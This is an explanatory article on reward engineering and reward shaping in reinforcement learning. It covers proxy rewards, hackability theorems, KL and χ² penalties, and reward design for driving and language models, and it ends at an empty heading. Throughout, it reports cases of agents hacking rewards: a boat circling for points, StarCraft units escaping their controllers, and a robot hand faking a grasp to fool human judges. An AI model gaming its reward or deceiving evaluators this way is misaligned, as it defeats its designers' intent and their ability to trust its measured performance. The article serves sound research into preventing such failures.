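# Reward engineering and reward shaping: how to make reward functions hard to exploit

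## What are reward engineering and reward shaping, and how are rewards exploited?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts to collect more reward over time. People decide how to compute that number. Reward engineering means choosing what the reward measures before training begins, and reward shaping means changing an existing reward. Much of the work on shaping has aimed at faster learning. These choices also matter for safety, because training adjusts the program to increase the reward as written, and the program can learn to get a high reward without behaving as its designers intended.

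### States, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is what it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the tilt and speed of a bicycle. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An episode is one run from start to finish.

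Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

The survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a robot crossing a grid receives +10 for stepping onto the goal square and −1 for stepping onto any other. If γ = 0.9 and the robot starts three moves from the goal, the direct route has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. If the robot wastes two moves, the return drops to about 3.1, and if it never reaches the goal, the return is −10. An optimal policy is one with the highest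 possible expected return ("expected" because the environment may involve chance). In this grid, it takes the direct route.

Doubling both rewards would double all of these returns, so the direct route would still have the highest return. In effect, a reward function ranks policies from best to worst, and two functions with quite different numbers can produce the same ranking.

### True rewards and proxies

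The true reward is the function that would express exactly what the designers want. For most tasks nobody can write it down, so designers train on a proxy reward instead. Even when they can write it down, it is sometimes useless for training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning gets no signal to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. At a NetHack competition in 2021, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there over and over.

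Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails to achieve the intended goal or harms it. A proxy can be hacked, roughly speaking, if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

### The boat and the bicycle

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players, even though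 it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling the lagoon scored higher than any way of finishing the course normally. A stronger algorithm would, if anything, have found this strategy sooner. OpenAI attributed the problem to the use of "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

The bicycle is older, and its flaw got in by another door. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A reward for arrival alone would have come far too seldom, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal. They attached no charge to riding away from it. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, as a passage that Klassen (2016), in the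 slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes from the original makes clear. On one side of each circle the bicycle was heading for the goal and earning reward, and the other side cost nothing. (Retellings drift. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), for instance, the circles are small and the bicycle collects its reward for moving near the goal.)

Klassen illustrates the flaw with a diagram of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. Going directly from the far end to the goal therefore yields −3 + 100 = 97, and any detour lowers the total. Adding 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal changes this. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each forward-and-back pair gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back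 and forth for long enough will collect more reward than any agent that goes to the goal and stops.

With discounting, whether the added reward changes the optimal policy depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, the direct ride is worth about 103 and endless shuttling about 51, so the direct ride is still optimal. At γ = 0.999, the direct ride is worth about 106 and shuttling about 501, so the same bonus makes shuttling better than the direct ride. This dependence on γ is one reason why reading a reward function is a poor way to find out whether an agent will exploit it.

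Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known "bugs" of this sort to added rewards that lack a particular mathematical form. With rewards of that form, an agent that moves away from a promising state loses the reward it got for moving towards it.

In both cases the proxy rewarded a means (hitting targets, heading the right way) as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show that this can lead to very bad behavior, even when the intermediate steps being rewarded are sensible. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and then returns to waiting. Policies are judged by their average reward per step rather than by a discounted return. Suppose that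 M is 100 and that the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Repeating the cycle then earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives a twentieth of M, or 5. Under the proxy, staying in the intermediate state forever earns 5 per step, while repeating the cycle earns only about 1.03. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can get.

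This problem arises only when the agent cannot visit the goal often and can stay at an intermediate step that earns reward. Many environments have neither feature, and rewards for intermediate steps often work well in practice. But the example shows that a small error in the reward can cause a large loss.

### Faulty rewards and leaky environments

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, so the scoring favours the wrong behaviour even though the agent follows the environment's rules. In the second, the environment is under-constrained, so a bug or an omission lets the agent get around the task even when the scoring is reasonable.

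Experiments with the game StarCraft II exposed flaws in both the reward and the software around the game. Researchers set up small battles in which a separate agent controlled each unit, and they rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. The shields of one army, the Protoss, grow back, so the agents learned to leave Protoss units alive, wait for the shields to recover and then shoot them down again. Earlier experiments had no damage reward and instead used a reward for winning, which measured roughly what the researchers wanted. The rewards rose, and the researchers believed that the agents were learning to fight until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at fighting, then took over the army. This flaw was in the software, and the researchers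 fixed it by changing how the simulator treated its boundary.

Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the categories is blurry. They would have classified the runaway armies as a case of flawed rewards if the researchers had responded by adding a penalty for losing control. The boat example could also change categories, because the same scoring rule would have given the agent no reason to circle if the targets in the lagoon had not reappeared. Since the category depends partly on the fix, the distinction is more useful for deciding where to make a fix than for classifying what happened. Changing the reward can compensate for a leak in the environment, but only if somebody has noticed the leak or can describe it in advance.

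### What the two terms cover

Authors use "reward engineering" and "reward shaping" loosely, sometimes within one paper. Ibrahim and colleagues first define engineering as creating the reward function and shaping as modifying it later to speed up learning "without altering the optimal policy". A few pages later, they describe shaping as the most common name for all methods of this kind and engineering as the broader set of techniques. Their first definition would also exclude the bicycle example, where the extra reward plainly altered the optimal policy, although the paper that reported it has "shaping" in its title. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) has a definition that is easier to work with. It treats shaping as training on the sum of the true reward and a shaping reward, and leaves it as a separate question whether a given case of shaping is safe.

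"Shaping" has two senses as well. The older one comes from animal training, where a trainer rewards partial progress towards a trick. In reinforcement learning, this means adding guidance to a sparse reward, as with the bicycle. The newer sense is used in work on language models, where researchers apply a function, such as a cap on very high scores, to the scores that a trained network gives to answers. This changes how much the scores are worth relative to one another, without adding guidance about the task.

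From here on, reward engineering means choosing what a reward measures, and how, before training begins. Reward shaping means changing an existing reward, either by adding terms to it or by transforming its values (reward transformation). Some shaping is policy-invariant, meaning that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Reward repair is shaping intended to remove an exploit by changing which policies are optimal.

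The two aims conflict. The CoastRunners score ranks circling the lagoon above finishing the race, so a change that preserves the ranking of all policies still favors circling, however much it speeds up learning. Getting the boat to finish the race requires changing the ranking, and then there is no guarantee that the good parts of the old ranking survive.

### Rewards for language models

A language model is a network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It first learns by imitating a very large body of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is, in the simplest case, one answer. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete.

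For qualities such as helpfulness or tone, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers from human preferences. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard method, which Marklund and colleagues set out in a general form, assumes that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

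P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary.

A reward model approximates people's choices, and those choices only approximate what is good. An agent can therefore exploit the reward even when the model predicts people's choices accurately. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people judged short video clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp objects, all shown from a single angle. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and the researchers had to add visual cues so that the judges could perceive depth.

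To limit this kind of drift, developers commonly add a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another). They keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference policy and subtract a charge from the reward of each answer:

reward = r(answer) − β × ln(probability under the model ÷ probability under the reference policy)

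The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy receives a penalty of about 2.3β. An answer that has become less likely receives a negative penalty, which raises its reward, but the average penalty over the model's own answers is never negative. The penalty is used because a reward model has typically learned from answers much like those of the reference policy, and its scores for very different text are less trustworthy.

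Mathematics and programming tasks can use a verifiable reward, which is computed by a fixed check instead of a learned scorer. A script compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's program against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The check is still a proxy, because a test suite covers only some of the possible inputs, and a program that merely looks up the expected outputs for those inputs also passes.

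## Can any simplified reward be safe to optimise?

Test suites and game scores both simplify what their designers want. A proxy can leave out a great deal and still be safe to optimise as hard as possible, provided it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such proxies almost never exist for agents that choose their actions with some randomness, as most trained agents do.

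Their definition compares two reward functions by how they rank policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the other. The rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and an unhackable pair if there are none. Ties do not count, so a proxy may score two policies equally even though the true reward separates them. Whether a pair is hackable also depends on which policies are under consideration, and that turns out to matter a great deal.

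### A robot with three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. It has eight possible plans, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, so the true rewards are [1, 1, 1], and the proxy omits the kitchen, giving [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable because no plan with a higher proxy return has a lower true return, although the robot may well ignore the kitchen. If the proxy omits the bedroom too, giving [1, 0, 0], the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then has a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0) but a lower true return (1 against 2).

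A proxy can also include every room but ignore the differences in their value. Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1], which counts rooms, and the true values are [1, 1.5, 2]. The two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together and the most valuable is worth 2, so a plan with more rooms is always better and the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are now worth less.

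So far, the robot has followed a fixed plan. The safe pairs stop being safe once it may act at random. With the earlier true rewards of [1, 1, 1] and proxy of [1, 1, 0], always cleaning the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only on heads has an expected return of 0.5 under both, so the proxy ranks it higher than always cleaning the kitchen and the true reward ranks it lower.

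### Why randomness leaves so little room

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for the set of all stochastic policies (those that assign probabilities to actions), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions but nothing about how the environment behaves.

The proof rests on the fact that return is linear in visits. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is then

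J = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and a reward function has a direction in that space along which return rises fastest, unless it gives every policy the same return. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space, so a small enough step from a policy inside the region reaches another policy, which makes the pair hackable. The only exceptions are pairs whose rewards have the same direction and pairs in which a reward gives every policy the same return.

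A blog post by one of the paper's authors, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives a version of the argument without the geometry. Suppose that a pair is unhackable and that neither reward is indifferent between all policies. Some policy must then be best under both rewards, and some policy must be worst under both. An agent can mix the two by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode, and the return of the mix rises steadily with the weight on the best policy. Now take any other policy. Suppose it is worth as much as a 70 percent mix under the true reward but only as much as a 50 percent mix under the proxy. The 60 percent mix then has a lower true return than this policy and a higher proxy return, which contradicts the assumption. So every policy must match the same mix under both rewards, and the two rankings are identical. (This argument needs an agent that remembers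 its coin toss. The geometric proof also covers agents that look only at the current state.)

Two rewards can rank policies identically but have different numbers, like the doubled rewards in the grid. Adding a potential-based term of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described also preserves the ranking. But such changes don't simplify the reward, because the proxy must still contain all the true reward's information about which policy is better.

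Restricting attention to sensible policies is of limited help. The theorem still applies if a designer disregards policies that act very randomly, or policies with low proxy returns, which a good learning algorithm would not settle on. The blog post adds that it also applies to policies close to some starting policy. Each of these sets contains a small solid region, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

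Finite sets of policies are different, which is why the robot with eight fixed plans had safe proxies. If at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks some policies above others but doesn't match the true ranking. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it swaps places, so at the first tie the reward gives equal value to two policies that used to differ, without reversing any pair. For the robot, lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 reverses nothing until the reward passes 0, when cleaning nothing starts to outrank cleaning the kitchen. Setting it to exactly 0 gives the safe proxy [1, 1, 0].

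Even with a finite set of policies, there is little freedom to simplify. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies and therefore 24 conceivable rankings without ties. Reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. In each of the 12, a designer can tie just two of the six pairs of policies without tying all four policies together. The blog post concludes that the finite exception is unlikely to help much in practice, because it amounts to small perturbations of the original reward.

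### A hackable reward may never be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It is symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against a proxy just as much as the reverse. They give the example of a dishwashing reward that would undervalue solving climate change, which hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The definition also ignores size, so a pair of rewards is hackable even if a policy change that raises the proxy return lowers the true return by only a millionth.

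Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition by either ignoring reversals below some threshold or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them, which would require assumptions about the path training takes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead applies the definition to only two policies, the best one under the current proxy and a reference policy.

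The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but it does not imply that an agent will find an exploit. It also undermines the common hope that a reward can be safe because its task is narrow, since such a reward is hackable relative to everything else people care about. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

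### Testing nine proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to measure how often proxies fail. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, larger agents got less true reward than smaller ones.

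The proxies had three kinds of fault. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and one of these led to hacking. Another four replaced the measure of the goal with a different one, and three of these led to hacking. The ninth monitored traffic speed only near a motorway junction, and it also led to hacking. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but the proportions fit the intuition that weighting the right quantities wrongly is a milder error than measuring the wrong quantity.

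In four of the five failures, the true reward fell suddenly at some model size. In the clearest example, networks controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight delay to other traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which tests on the small networks would not have revealed. The many cars already on the motorway could then keep their speed, so the average speed rose even though the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

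Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied other measures of capability, namely training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy return about the same but reduced the true return. One Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, looked harmless across network sizes, but with longer training the agent's true reward rose at first and then fell.

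Greater capability sometimes helped. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points. The insulin case is a less convincing failure than the others. Pan and colleagues used the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, so the larger agents counted as failing because they gave safer but more expensive treatment.

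These experiments are from 2022, and some of the networks were tiny (one that Pan and colleagues used as a trusted baseline had a single layer of four units), so the sizes at which behaviour changed can't be used to predict when it would change in current systems. Other work supports the general pattern. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot for which better optimisation produced cartwheels, with scores so high that they broke the simulator. In later work on language models, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. It left out the usual comparison with an agent trained directly on the true reward, because with enough optimisation that agent could hack the large model too. The paper didn't measure this as a trend, but its remark suggests that a better reward model delays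 the problem more than it removes it.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply bad by computing the correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 runs of each agent. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, and hacking occurred anyway. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents near the start of training, so a designer who checked the proxy against early behaviour would have been reassured.

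### When the proxy omits something people value

Hackability concerns how policies are ranked, not the size of the loss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how large the loss can become when a proxy leaves out part of what matters. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's reward includes only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

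Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. If the system starts with every attribute at 5, the total is 20. An agent rewarded only for revenue and engagement will push those two up to about 7.1 each, which leaves no resources for diversity and well-being. The total drops to about 14.1, although both attributes in the proxy have improved a lot.

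The damage stops there because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The general theorem covers cases where they can. For any level of total value, however low, full optimisation of the proxy will eventually bring the total down to that level or below if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of omitted attributes and every optimisation method.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical requirements, this holds if each attribute yields less and less value per unit of resources as it grows, with the yield shrinking towards zero. The agent must also optimise without limit, and the omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. In the cleaning robot example, the attributes do not compete. Cleaning the attic uses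 nothing that the kitchen needs, so a proxy that omits the kitchen merely leaves it dirty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the agent can keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, each gain in the proxy is a real gain, provided the proxy correctly weights the attributes it includes. This is difficult because the agent must avoid affecting a large and unknown list of things. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. This provably helps as long as the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

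### Judging a proxy against a reference policy

Nobody can list everything a proxy omits, but designers can often identify acceptable behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on such behaviour. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and that the proxy makes sense within that range. Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive normally, because drivers don't normally stop on a slip road indefinitely.

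Their definition therefore starts from a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, a number above zero, across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising that proxy would lower the true return, but nobody would call it hacking. The definition also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

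The choice of reference affects the measured correlation between a simplified reward and the true one. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation when they replaced commute time with speed and compared whole runs by the agents in training. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clearly positive correlation for the same substitution when they compared single steps under human-like driving.

From this definition Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true reward:

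true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy in average discounted reward per step, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how much the policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. It is the ratio of the policy's share of visits to each state-action pair to the reference policy's share, averaged over the policy's own visits, minus 1. The bound applies only when the reference policy also visits every state-action pair that the policy visits.

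With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the policy obtains the same proxy gain by moving further away, so that χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The bound depends on χ² because part of the proxy does not track the true reward. A policy can inflate that part only by changing what it visits, and χ² limits how much it can do so.

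Laidlaw and colleagues propose training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a smaller penalty when the correlation is higher. The reference policy has zero gain and zero χ², so its bound is zero. A policy that maximises the bound therefore has a bound of at least zero, which means its true return is no lower than the reference policy's. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the guarantee compares the final policy with only one other policy. Improvement is not guaranteed. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

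### Why the penalty should cover states

The KL penalty depends only on the probabilities of actions, and in many environments that is too weak. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the reference policy action by action, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities, including the KL penalty, can guarantee that this won't happen. Pan and colleagues had earlier met a related difficulty when they tried to detect hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one task.

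The distinction disappears for a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, because there are no states to visit beyond the prompt and the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to return when developers train models on multi-turn conversations or with tools.

They also prefer χ² to KL because it penalises unusual behaviour more heavily. If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, the KL penalty uses the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 6.9, while the χ² penalty uses the ratio minus one, 999.

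Visit shares are hard to compute directly, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimates the ratio from its output. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on three of Pan and colleagues' environments, a language model and a small grid world. For insulin dosing, the true reward was now patient health, and the proxy favoured saving money on insulin. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes and earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is always better.

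| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
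| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to a worse result than the reference policy. The insulin result supports the theory best, because the penalty on actions gave no improvement, while the penalty on states and actions closed about 86 percent of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty on states and actions closed only about 11 percent of the gap, and for the language model it improved only slightly on the ordinary KL penalty. Penalising states alone was less reliable, and in traffic it barely improved on the reference policy.

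These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers can find only by using the true reward. The theory suggests a strength, but it depends on r, and estimating r requires judging the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against an adversarially chosen reward, and reports better worst-case performance and more stable results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

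## How are rewards designed from the start in robotics, games and control?

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014), Daniel Dewey argued that designing rewards becomes more important and more difficult as learning systems become more general and autonomous. A weak agent cannot carry out most of the strategies that a faulty reward would favour, so the fault may never matter. A more capable agent can carry out more of them, so its designer has to rule them out beforehand. Pan and colleagues later found this pattern in five of their nine proxies, so it is only a tendency.

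In robotics, games and control, designers mostly write the reward by hand, as a sum of terms computed from the state. Rewards for self-driving cars are unusually well documented. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They reconstructed ten of the rewards in detail, mostly by writing to their designers.

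One of the ten will serve as a running example. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) trained a simulated car to get through a roundabout, with this reward every tenth of a second:

reward = min(v, 10 − v) − 0.5 × (steering angle)² − 0.1

The first term is largest when the speed v is 5 metres per second. A collision subtracts a further 10 from the reward, and leaving the lane subtracts 1.

### Outcomes or means

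A designer first has to decide whether to reward results or the behaviour that should lead to them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that produced it. The standard textbooks recommend such rewards. Chen's steering term departs from this advice because it encourages driving straight, which is at most a means to driving well and is wrong at a roundabout.

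An agent rewarded for a means to a goal may keep pursuing it when it no longer serves that goal. One of the driving rewards penalizes lane changes, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another rewards a racing car for staying in the middle of the track, and its designers reported that this was partly why the car missed the fastest line.

Knox and colleagues distinguish this from a trade-off between two real aims, such as saving fuel and staying safe. If those aims have the right weights, giving up some of one for more of the other can be an improvement. But a car that gives up safety to stay centred in its lane gains nothing anyone wanted.

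Designers still reward the means to an outcome because the outcome itself is rare, as in NetHack. Measuring an outcome also involves choices that are easy to get wrong. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

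### States and repeatable events

An agent rewarded for an event may find a way to make it happen again. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust and learns to eject the dust so it can collect it again. Rewarding a clean floor instead would remove that incentive, because ejecting dust would lower the reward.

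The same fault occurs in rewards written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid game in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5 percent of the time. A bonus that the agent can collect only once per episode prevents this, although it may still change which route is best.

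An agent can also exploit a reward for being in a particular state by staying there. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for the agent to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. One participant in the study set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both.

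The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, even though its ranking of states looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Standing at the water earns about 0.3 per step. A successful trip earns roughly 9 × 0.3 on the way out and 10 for ten steps of eating, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most trips would go worse, because the agent has only a 39 percent chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty.

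### Weighting several aims

Driving involves progress, safety, comfort, the law and other aims, and the usual reward is a weighted sum of them. If an aim's weight is too low, the agent can gain reward by sacrificing that aim. At Chen's preferred speed the car earns about 10 per metre, so the penalty for a collision equals the reward for one metre of driving. In the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017, the penalty for destroying the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A collision also ends the episode in that setup, so the main deterrent is the loss of reward for further progress.

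If collisions are weighted too heavily, a car that still drives badly may correctly learn that the safest policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

They also warn against counting an outcome twice. For example, penalties for collisions and for repairs both cover damage to the car, which makes their combined effect hard to judge. They propose expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no weights. Governments already put a price on some of the outcomes that are hardest to value. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. As far as they knew, nobody had yet trained a car on such a reward.

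### Ending the episode

The rules that end an episode affect the return as much as the reward does. An agent gains by ending the episode early if most steps carry a negative reward, and by prolonging it if most carry a positive one.

*Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses a reward of the first type. It penalizes the car at every step for differing from a target speed and gives a penalty of 50 for a collision, which ends the episode. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that stays parked until time runs out receives a total reward of −3,711. Crashing at once would give only about −50, so a car that cannot yet drive does far better by crashing than by waiting.

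Chen's reward creates the opposite incentive. Driving at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 per step, and reaching the goal ends the episode, so the car earns nothing more. If the route takes 25 seconds at that speed, arriving earns 1,225, while driving for the full 50 seconds without arriving would earn 2,450. A second rule works against this by also ending the episode when the car strays more than two metres from its route. Removing that rule, perhaps to make training more forgiving, could create an exploit without any change to the reward.

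### What the reward may observe

In a simulator, the reward can use facts that the agent's sensors miss. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020) used the simulator's record of traffic lights and obstacles to set a target speed for their car. An agent cannot fool such a reward by manipulating a camera's view, as the robot did by placing its hand in front of the object. But this information is available only in training, so nobody can compute the same reward on a real road to check how well the car drives.

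When a reward relies on a sensor or a classifier, the agent can pursue a high reading instead of the outcome the reading is meant to measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a grid world in which two sensors agreed about every square during training, so training could not reveal the problem with a reward that used only one of them. In the test world, some squares registered as the target on the first sensor and as grass on the second. An agent whose reward used only the first sensor went straight to those squares.

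Giving a reward function more information doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues stopped generated reward functions from using written descriptions of game events, success on one task rose from 55 to 87 percent in runs with five random seeds. The reward functions had apparently become too specific to those descriptions.

### Checking a reward before training

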